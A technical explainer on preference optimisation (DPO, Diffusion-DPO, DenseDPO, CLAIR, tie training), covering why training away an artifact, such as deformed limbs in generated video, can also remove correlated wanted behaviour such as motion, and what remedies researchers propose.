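# Removing unwanted behaviours from generative models without losing the desirable behaviours correlated with them

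## What is being removed, what is being kept, and how models are trained on preferences

*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-to-video model that generated a dancer with deformed limbs. After training on people's choices between pairs of clips, the model generated the limbs correctly, but the dancer hardly moved.

Training a finished generative model (one that produces text, images or video) to stop doing one thing can also remove related behaviours that developers want to keep. For example, a language model trained not to flatter may also stop giving way to correct arguments. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether it can be avoided.

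An *artifact* is an unwanted feature of a model's outputs that an intervention aims to remove, such as distorted limbs, a stock phrase or flattery. A *correlated desirable behaviour* is something people want that tends to occur with the artifact, in the data or in the model, so removing the artifact may also reduce it. In the dancer example, this behaviour is vigorous movement. A *side effect* is any change in behaviour that the intervention did not aim for, whether or not anyone minds it.

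Two behaviours can be correlated in the data or linked inside the model. Wu and colleagues observe that lively generated clips usually contain visible faults while slow ones are clean, so people who pick the cleaner clip mostly pick the stiller one. This correlation is in the data, and a different choice of clips would break it. But if the same weights serve both behaviours, changing one shifts the other however carefully someone balances the examples. The observable effect of such a link is *behavioural coupling*, where training a model towards one behaviour brings out another that nobody trained. Each kind of link can also contribute to the other. The clips in the dancer's case came from video models, and slow clips look cleaner because these models handle fast motion badly.

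### Two kinds of generative model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y|x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The literature calls $\pi$ a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Anyone with the weights can compute $\log \pi(y|x)$ exactly for any given response by adding up the log probabilities of its steps. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so training that makes a flattering answer less likely raises the total probability of other answers, which may not be the ones people wanted.

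A model trained only to predict internet text does not yet work well as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which names George W. Bush and then continues with text about an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert divides this further training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Instruction tuning raises the probability of particular text, token by token. Preference tuning works on whole responses and also uses examples of what to avoid, so it is the obvious tool for removing an artifact.

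Diffusion models, which produce most generated images and video, start from noise and remove it step by step. In training, a program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as $t$ rises. The network takes $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$ as input and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ of the noise. Its training loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$. To generate a sample, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) says that the classic version of this procedure typically takes 1,000 steps, and that early steps set the global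 structure while later ones add fine detail. According to Wu and colleagues, the early steps in video generation also control the overall motion.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled better (the winner, $y_w$) and one worse (the loser, $y_l$). Datasets of these pairs vary widely in size. Wu and colleagues had people compare clips for 30,000 prompts and kept about 10,000 pairs after discarding ties. Pick-a-Pic v2, a public set of image comparisons, has roughly 900,000 pairs.

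To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that every output has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

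Two outputs with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

The preference model does not represent the reasons for a choice. Someone who prefers a clean, calm clip to a distorted, lively one supplies one bit of information, and the fitted score can attribute that preference to the limbs, the calm, the colours or any other difference between the clips. Only other pairs, in which those features vary separately, can show which of them influenced the choice.

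### What a KL penalty measures

The older way to use preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model $r$ to the pairs. They then adjust the language model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

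$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the intervention. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

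This is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained model, of the log of the ratio between each output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Such a term is an *anchor*, a part of the training objective that penalises movement away from the reference model or from good data. Rafailov and colleagues want this term because the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, and because the trained model can otherwise collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

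The KL divergence is averaged over the trained model's current outputs, so a KL penalty guards better against new oddities than against the quiet disappearance of something people liked. If a model drops a behaviour that used to appear in a tenth of its outputs and leaves the relative odds of everything else alone, the divergence is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11. If a tenth of its outputs come to show something the reference produced once in a thousand times, again with the other relative odds unchanged, the divergence is about 0.37. Even losing a behaviour that appeared in half the outputs gives a divergence of only 0.69. Yet the usual complaint after removing an artifact is that a good behaviour disappeared with it.

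### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. For any reward, the penalised objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is the reference with its probabilities reweighted by reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes them sum to one again. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But solving for the reward gives

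$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly on the pairs. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio that records how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an output:

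$$\rho_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over the dataset $\mathcal D$, which contains prompts $x$, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference, $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\beta$ is a positive number. When training starts from the reference, both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner's probability rises relative to the loser's, compared with their probabilities under the reference.

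Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. Updates are weighted by how wrong the model's current ranking is, so pairs it already separates well contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

The strength parameter $\beta$ has the same role as in the KL penalty. Under the exact solution, a reward gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$. A gap of 1 is a mild preference, with the winner chosen in 73% of comparisons. It multiplies the odds by 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. Lai and colleagues write that a small $\beta$ moves the policy far from the reference and reduces diversity, while a large one keeps the reference's diversity but limits the gain in reward.

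DPO's KL constraint is implicit, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it. It enters through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the ratios, and no KL term is calculated. This gives weaker protection than the derivation suggests. RLHF samples the model's current outputs and penalises their drift, whereas the DPO loss is computed only on the outputs in the dataset and does not measure changes to any others. Even within a pair, the loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected outputs. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the preferred output's own probability can fall while the margin grows, an effect called likelihood displacement.

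The reference also sets the starting line, which matters when the artifact is an ingrained habit. Say the reference gives the loser a hundred times the probability of the winner. Training that cuts the ratio to twenty has lowered the loss (from 0.69 to 0.62 at $\beta=0.1$), yet the model still produces the loser far more often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out when even the exact solution of the RLHF objective puts the winner ahead:

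$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives wherever this fails, which seems too strong. The substitution used to derive DPO is an identity whichever output the model favours, and they acknowledge that RLHF would also favour the loser in such a case. They are more convincing when they warn that a falling DPO loss is not evidence that the model now favours the winner.

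### Denoising error in place of probability

DPO needs $\log\pi(y|x)$, which is intractable for a diffusion model because an image's probability sums over every denoising path that could have produced it. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) avoids having to compute it. Lai and colleagues present the derivation, which is roughly as follows.

Treat the preference as one between whole denoising paths instead of finished images. The log-ratio for a path is then a sum of log-ratios for its single steps. Jensen's inequality allows the sum to give way to one step, drawn at random and scaled up by the number of steps $T$, at the price of minimising an upper bound on the loss and not the loss itself. Each step is a Gaussian, and the log-probability of a Gaussian is, up to a constant, a negative squared error. So the log-ratio between the trained and the reference model turns into a difference in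 how well they estimate the noise:

$$D(x_t)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

$D$ is negative when the trained model estimates the noise more accurately than the reference does. In the notation of Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, slightly condensed, the loss is

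$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Diff\text{-}DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big(D(x_t^{w})-D(x_t^{l})\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $x_t^w$ and $x_t^l$ are the winner and the loser with noise added, $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level, and the average runs over pairs, noise levels and noise samples. The loss goes down if the model becomes better at denoising the winner or worse at denoising the loser, and it does not distinguish between the two.

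The video version that Wu and colleagues use has the same form, except that their network predicts a velocity, the difference $\epsilon-x_0$ between noise and clean video, so velocity errors replace noise errors. They set $\beta$ to 500. This can't be compared directly with the much smaller values in the language example, because here $\beta$ multiplies differences of squared errors rather than of log-probabilities.

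A toy experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the reference model only loosely constrains the model being trained. They took two-dimensional points from eight Gaussian clusters, labelled half the clusters as winners and half as losers, and fine-tuned a small diffusion model with Diffusion-DPO on random pairs. Ideally, the model would keep the winning clusters and drop the rest. The trained model strayed from that distribution, and when training ran too long it overfitted and lost variety. This setup is far simpler than video generation, but its pairs did not confuse faults with motion, so bad pairs cannot be the only reason a model loses desirable behaviour.

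Researchers disagree about why preference training removes wanted behaviour along with unwanted behaviour, and about how to prevent it. Some blame the pairs: if winners and losers differ in motion as well as in visual faults, training will act on both differences. Others blame the objective, because a loss that depends only on the margin between winner and loser lets the model widen that margin in many ways, some of them harmful. Others think the damage comes from changing weights that have nothing to do with the artifact, and would restrict training to the weights that do. Another possible explanation is that earlier training had already tied the two behaviours together, so neither better pairs nor a better loss will fully separate them. Some researchers would instead leave the weights unchanged and correct the model's outputs during generation.

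## The view that the training pairs are at fault

On this view, a model loses a wanted behaviour because that behaviour appeared mostly in the rejected outputs of the training pairs, so training makes it rarer along with the unwanted behaviour. The remedy is to change the pairs rather than the loss function or the weights.

### An invented collection of clips

Suppose a video model produces dynamic and calm clips in equal numbers, and 60% of the dynamic clips have a visible fault, compared with 10% of the calm ones. Annotators see random pairs and judge them only on faults, with no preference about motion. If both clips are clean, or both are faulty, they call a tie.

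Of 1,000 random pairs, 500 compare a dynamic clip with a calm one. The calm clip wins 270 of these, the dynamic clip wins 20, and 210 are ties, so the calm clip wins 93% of the comparisons that have a winner. Another 250 pairs contain two dynamic clips, and 120 of them have a winner. The last 250 contain two calm clips, and 45 of them have a winner. After the developers drop the ties, 455 pairs remain. Dynamic clips make up 140 of the winners (31%) and 390 of the losers (86%).

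A person who always picked the clip with less motion, and guessed at random when both moved equally, would choose the preferred clip 77% of the time without looking for faults. A model can likewise lower its loss by reducing motion in everything it generates.

If the developers keep only the pairs whose two clips move equally, 165 decided pairs remain, and dynamic clips make up 73% of both the winners and the losers. Favouring calm clips no longer helps to predict the winner, so only faults are left to learn from. However, this filter discards almost two thirds of the data. Real motion also varies continuously, so few random pairs would match closely. Generating matched pairs is more practical than searching for them.

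### Pairs that share their motion

Wu and colleagues faced almost the same situation with their video model. They asked annotators to consider text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency (whether things stay stable from frame to frame), but not the amount of movement. Each clip started from different random noise, so two clips for the same prompt could move very differently.

Their remedy is to start both clips from the same real video. They take a real video $x$ that fits the prompt, choose a guidance level $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and mix in two separate draws of noise:

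$$x_n^0=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^0,\qquad x_n^1=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^1$$

The model then denoises each mixture from step $n=\mathrm{round}(\eta N)$ down to step 1, where $N$ is the usual number of steps. With $\eta=1$ nothing of the real video remains, and with $\eta$ near zero both copies come out almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues drew $\eta$ at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair. In a 40-step process, $\eta=0.75$ skips the first ten steps. Those steps control the overall motion, so both clips keep the real video's movement and differ in local detail.

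Shared motion also allows finer labels. In two unrelated five-second clips, the third second of one has no counterpart in the other. In a matched pair it does, so annotators can compare the clips second by second. Let $l_f$ be $+1$ if the first clip is better in segment $f$ and $-1$ if the second is. Let $D_f$ be the trained model's denoising error in that segment minus the reference model's. The loss becomes

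$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Dense}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_{f}l_f\,\big(D_f(x_t^0)-D_f(x_t^1)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where the sum covers only segments with a clear winner. This is the method that Wu and colleagues call DenseDPO.

In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment. A single label for such a pair either records a tie or trains the model to reproduce the segments where the winning clip was worse. Over 80% of pairs had at least one usable segment, while only about a third of whole-clip comparisons produced a winner. Segment labels take longer to collect, so Wu and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs this way and 30,000 for each of the other two methods, with similar annotation time for each.

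They tested the results on MotionBench, their set of 419 prompts that call for dynamic action. Two automatic tools scored the clips: VBench, a suite of video measurements, and VisionReward, a model trained on human judgements of video.

| Training | Dynamic degree (VBench) | Dynamic degree (VisionReward) | Imaging quality (VBench) | Visual quality (VisionReward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained model) | 83.69 | 0.840 | 56.26 | 0.112 |
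| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 0.709 | 61.20 | 0.172 |
| Matched pairs, whole-clip labels | 79.95 | 0.839 | 59.84 | 0.152 |
| Matched pairs, segment labels | 84.73 | 0.858 | 61.52 | 0.179 |

Ordinary DPO lowered VBench's dynamic degree by 11 points, and matching the pairs recovered about two thirds of that loss. Measured with VisionReward, which itself favours still clips, the recovery was nearly complete. On a second set of 128 prompts, the matched pairs raised VBench's dynamic degree slightly above its starting value (84.69 against 84.16). Segment labels recovered the rest of the loss on the first set and also gave the best picture quality. In a user study, people rated the DenseDPO clips as much more dynamic than those from ordinary DPO and about equal in other respects.

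These results are the strongest evidence that the training pairs are at fault, but the comparison changes two things at once. Wu and colleagues selected the real videos for strong motion, so the guided clips share their movement within each pair and also show more clean, vigorous movement overall. Either difference could have preserved motion in the model's videos. The published ablations vary the labels but not the pairing. One of them does rule out a simpler explanation for the gain from segment labels, which is that people judge short clips more carefully. When Wu and colleagues trained on a single label per clip, the majority vote of its segment labels, the scores fell to the level of ordinary whole-clip labels.

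### Why matching alone costs quality

Matched pairs with whole-clip labels gave worse picture quality than ordinary DPO. One reason Wu and colleagues offer is that guided clips are less varied, because each pair stays close to one real video, so the same number of labels covers a narrower range of clips.

The other reason is more troubling for anyone who hopes that closer matching is always better. Training on a pair pushes the denoising error down on the winner and up on the loser. In regions where the two clips are nearly identical, these pushes nearly cancel, and the larger one decides the direction. Write $E^w$ and $E^l$ for the trained model's squared errors on the noised winner and loser. The gradient of the loss is then

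$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[C\,\nabla_\theta(E^w-E^l)\big],\qquad C>0$$

Wu and colleagues argue that the loser's error is larger than the winner's even in the loser's good regions, because a deformed arm disturbs the network's estimates for the rest of the frame. If so, the loser's push outweighs the winner's in those regions, and the model gets worse at denoising the parts that both clips took from real footage.

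They tested the premise on Flux-dev, an openly available image model. They blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each of 5,195 real images, then compared the model's error outside the patch on the blurred and original versions. The error was higher for the blurred versions, and the gap grew as the blur increased. This supports the first half of the argument, but it does not show that training then degrades those regions, because the model was not trained during the test.

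Segment labels help because the loss ignores seconds in which neither clip is better. Wu and colleagues would ideally label every pixel. An anchored loss addresses the same problem by limiting how far training can push the model on the losing clip or away from good data.

### Minimal revisions of text

Language models have no early denoising steps to share, but one can build a matched pair by editing. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The model answers a prompt, and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revises the answer for clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the winner of the pair and the original answer the loser.

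In their worked example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one sentence and three in another. The revision corrects the first count and keeps the outline, but it also drops a closing question to the user and adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Training on this pair teaches a model to count correctly and, to some extent, to write promotional prose.

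D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and measured how similar the paired answers were. They used Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct tokens that two texts have in common:

| How the pair arises | Token overlap, % | Average edit distance, characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| A judge picks between two Llama answers | 39.06 | 1,258 |
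| GPT-4-turbo writes the winner from scratch | 24.35 | 1,607 |
| A judge picks between answers from other models | 18.05 | 1,203 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe CLAIR's lead as wide, but it is small over the pairs of Llama answers, and more than half the vocabulary still differs between an answer and its "minimal" revision. CLAIR's lead is much larger over the pairs whose winners GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. This comparison is more useful because a stronger model supplies every winner in both datasets. CLAIR produced the best model of the four, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues credit the close contrast rather than the stronger author. They also found that training on high-quality answers can make a model worse when the pairs differ in several uncontrolled ways.

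The main result, a 7.65% gain on the MixEval-Hard benchmark, comes from combining CLAIR with an anchored loss, so it can't be attributed to the pairs alone. A higher score on a general benchmark is also weak evidence about side effects, since Llama could have become more accurate and still stopped ending its responses with a question to the user.

### What ordinary pairs teach

Matching removes an unwanted difference from the pairs. Another approach keeps the ordinary pairs and adds examples that counteract the difference. The theory behind this approach also describes more precisely what a model learns from confounded data.

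Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, describe each output by a list of features $\phi$. Some are causal ($\phi_c$), meaning that they determine how good the output is. Others are spurious ($\phi_s$), meaning that they merely accompany good outputs in the training data. In their simplified model the log-probability of an output is a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant for each prompt. With $\tilde\theta$ for the change in the weights since the reference model and $\Delta\phi$ for the winner's features minus the loser's, the DPO loss on a pair is

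$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi\big)$$

This is logistic regression on feature differences. At the start of training the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$, so any feature more common among winners than losers gains weight from the first step.

The invented clips show how large this effect can be. Each clip scores 1 for cleanness if it is clean and 0 if it is faulty, and 1 for motion if it is dynamic and 0 if it is calm. Every decided pair has a clean winner and a faulty loser, so the average difference in cleanness, winner minus loser, is 1. The average difference in motion is 0.31 minus 0.86, or about −0.55. The first update therefore puts more than half a unit of weight against movement for every unit it puts on clean pictures.

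Later updates might undo this. Moya and colleagues approximate the loss for small margins and solve for the point where the gradient vanishes. With one causal and one spurious feature, the spurious weight settles at

$$\tilde\theta_s^{*}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

where each $\Sigma$ is the average product of two feature differences. The term with $\mu_s$ is the mean bias: winners simply have more, or less, of the spurious feature. The term with $\Sigma_{sc}$ is leakage, in which weight meant for the causal feature spills over to one that varies with it.

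Balancing a dataset corrects only the average bias. Suppose the preferred answer is worded more formally when the factual gap between two answers is large, and the rejected answer is worded more formally when the gap is small. Formality then averages out across the dataset, but it still predicts the size of the gap, so the model will put some weight on it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average style difference to teach a language model facts, acknowledges this limit. When fact and style are correlated, the method relies on keeping training short and gentle.

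Moya and colleagues conclude that more data from the same source cannot remove the reliance, since both terms depend on the distribution of the pairs and not on their number. They split the error after deployment into two parts. The first comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second comes from the spurious weights and does damage when the correlation changes. It stays the same size regardless of how many pairs the developers collect.

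The conclusion holds for most real datasets but not in general. In the invented collection, the two terms in the numerator are equal and cancel, so the weight on motion returns to zero. The same happens in logistic regression whenever the labels depend only on the causal features and the network represents those features perfectly. The network keeps relying on the spurious feature when that feature helps to predict the winner beyond what the causal features already predict, as it would if an annotator simply preferred calm clips.

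A network that can't reliably tell whether a clip is clean would do the same. Suppose its internal judgement of cleanness is wrong for one clip in five, at random. Motion then carries extra information about the label. By the same formula, the weight against movement settles at 0.87 times the weight in favour of cleanness, and more data of this kind will not reduce it. Video models that draw bad limbs probably also make mistakes in recognising them.

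### Training on ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, pairs of equally good outputs that differ only in the spurious feature. For the video model, these could be a calm clip and a dynamic clip that are both clean. A coin flip decides which of the two counts as the winner. If $m$ is the margin by which the model favours one of them, the average loss over both outcomes of the coin is

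$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is smallest at $m=0$, so a tie pulls the model towards indifference. Ties do not change $\mu_s$ in the formula for the spurious weight, but they raise $\Sigma_{ss}$ in the denominator. For the network that misreads one clip in five, adding one tie between a clean calm clip and a clean dynamic clip for every decided pair reduces the weight against movement by 58% and the weight in favour of cleanness by 15%.

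The weights measure change from the reference model, so indifference here means that the model keeps the mixture of calm and dynamic clips it produced before, which is what the developers wanted. Matched pairs also leave the mixture alone, but only because they contain no information about it, whereas ties can offset a bias that other pairs in the dataset create.

Many ties already exist. The invented annotators judged 210 pairs of a dynamic and a calm clip to be ties, and the developers discarded them all. Wu and colleagues discarded around 20,000 of their 30,000 ordinary comparisons as ties. Some of those pairs were presumably equal in quality but different in motion, and such pairs would have counteracted the bias.

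But somebody has to judge that two outputs are equally good. A discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research, addresses this problem. Nobody can observe directly whether an answer is good. A quick look gives a poor estimate, and careful inspection gives a better one, with a correlation to true quality of, say, 0.95. Ties chosen by careful inspection will reduce the model's reliance on whatever impresses people at a glance, but they cannot correct errors that the careful inspectors also make. If those inspectors tend to find calm clips more realistic, they will judge a dynamic clip equal to a calm one when it is in fact better, and some of the bias will survive.

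### Choosing which ties to use

Good ties take effort to make, so it helps to know which ones matter. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make each tie by editing the winner of an ordinary pair to change its spurious features and preserve the rest, then pairing the edited version with the original. They then train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and use it to decide which ties are worth adding.

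A tie on which that model is already indifferent teaches it nothing. If $d$ is the difference in spurious features between the two outputs, the gradient of the tie's loss with respect to the spurious weights is

$$g_s=\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)d$$

which vanishes at $m=0$ and levels off for large margins. The gradient alone does not settle a tie's value, because the rest of the training data resists the push, and more in some directions than in others. The full calculation estimates how far the solution would move if one added the tie with a small weight, and whether the move would reduce the overall reliance on spurious features. It needs the curvature of the training loss and a gradient for every candidate. Some ties turn out to be harmful by this measure.

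The less demanding rule picks the ties with the largest margins, in either direction, and requires only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to each output. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that no other rule based on margins alone does better on average if the spurious differences follow a Gaussian distribution shaped like that of the training data.

They tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one task the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed noise term determine which is better. Seven other details, such as the building's age, correlate positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. With 500 ties chosen by margin, the model picked the better hotel in 92.1% of the reversed cases, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. In the other task the winner is always the safer of two responses,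 and in training it usually contains more emojis. The test reverses the emoji pattern, and accuracy there was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. The rule that needs less computation matched the other on hotels and beat it on emojis. Choosing the ties helped less as their number approached the whole pool.

These tests show that ties reduce reliance on a known spurious feature in a small language model. They measure whether the model ranks two given texts correctly, which doesn't show that a wanted behaviour survives in what it writes. The features were also unusually easy to edit. Deleting an emoji takes one line of code, but turning a vigorous dance into a calm one of the same quality takes a good video model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural data and how many to use.

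### Winners and losers from different sources

All these methods try to make the two sides of a pair more alike. Using real data as the winners and the model's own outputs as the losers makes them less alike. This requires no labelling, and the winners contain no generated faults, but every pair then also differs in its source. Any feature that distinguishes real data from generated data, relevant or not, therefore predicts the winner in every pair.

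Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, encountered this problem in traffic simulation. Their model takes one second of a road scene as input and generates the next eight seconds of movement for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In one version of preference training, the preferred example was recorded human behaviour and the rejected example was the model's own simulation. In the other, both examples came from the model. Tian and Goel sampled 64 simulations of each scene and ranked them by how closely they matched the human recording on collisions, closeness to the road edge, clearance from others, control effort and speed. They used the 16 closest matches as preferred examples and the 16 furthest as rejected ones.

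Training the model on its own ranked simulations raised a realism score from 0.721 to 0.739, while training it to prefer human recordings over simulations left the score at 0.720. Given two simulations, the second model assigned the better one a higher likelihood only 52% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 84% for the first. It had mostly learned to raise the likelihood of the human recordings, which was already high because the model had trained on them earlier.

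To see what a model learns from such pairs, Tian and Goel trained a separate network to distinguish human recordings from simulations, which it did with 83% accuracy. When they had it rank pairs of simulations, it relied heavily on smoothness. Real vehicles obey physics and move smoothly, while simulated ones can zigzag. In one comparison, the network gave a probability of 0.19 to a simulation that zigzagged but was otherwise humanlike, and 0.88 to one that was smooth but unlike human driving. This demonstrates the shortcut in a classifier, but Tian and Goel did not test whether the traffic model, trained on the same kind of pairs, used the same cue. It may have, but the high initial likelihood of the human recordings could also explain its failure without any shortcut.

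A model may learn to tell the two sources apart even when they are more alike than a road and a simulator. Wu and colleagues also tried making the two clips of a pair with different guidance levels. The clip that stayed closer to the real video usually had fewer faults and so was usually the winner. The DPO loss fell quickly on this data, but the videos did not improve. Wu and colleagues suspect that different guidance levels leave statistical traces, which the model learned to recognise. Both clips came from the same model and the same real video, so changing one setting was apparently enough to make them distinguishable. CLAIR has a similar weakness, since GPT-4-turbo revised all the winners but not the losers.

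Supporters of real data answer that pairs of generated outputs also have a serious fault. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that many winning images in Pick-a-Pic v2, the large public set of image comparisons, contain visible artifacts or unnatural colours. The label means only that the other image was worse. A model trained on such pairs learns to prefer the less flawed image, and its training data may never include a flawless one.

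Their method, RealAlign, uses photographs as winners and is designed to reduce the difference in source in two stages. The first trains the model to give photographs a higher likelihood than its own samples, which brings its outputs closer to photographs. In the second, a program finds the most eye-catching region of a photograph, and an inpainting model (one that fills in part of an image) redraws that region from the prompt, usually making it worse. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO then trains the model on these matched pairs, with the original photograph as the winner and the altered copy as the loser. With 512 such pairs, Chen and colleagues report results competitive with conventional preference training on several automatic measures, for both Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

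The second stage improves on comparing photographs with unrelated generated images, because the two images in each pair now share their composition, subject and most of their pixels. But every losing image contains a patch made by the same inpainting model and no winning image does, so a network could still succeed by recognising that model's artefacts. The first stage deliberately trains the model to produce images that resemble its photographs in every respect. Chen and colleagues took these photographs from professional photography sites and kept those with above-average colourfulness, so the model may become less likely to produce a drab street on a grey afternoon when a user wants one.

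Whether the source does harm depends on which features come with it. Smooth movement is a real feature of human driving, and a traffic model should learn it. It became a problem because it was the easiest difference to detect, and the classifier weighted it more heavily than human-like driving.

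## The view that the training objective is at fault

The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected outputs, so a model can lower it while making both less likely. On this view, making both less likely damages the model even when the pairs are clean, and the remedy is a loss that also controls the probabilities of the preferred output and of the model's other outputs.

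Suppose training lowers the winner's log-probability by 2 and the loser's by 5. The margin has grown by 3, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times(-2+5)\big)=-\log\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.554$$

The loser is now 148 times less likely than under the reference model, but the winner is also 7.4 times less likely. Raising the winner's log-probability by 1 and lowering the loser's by 2 would have given the same loss. The probability removed from these two outputs has moved to outputs outside the pair.

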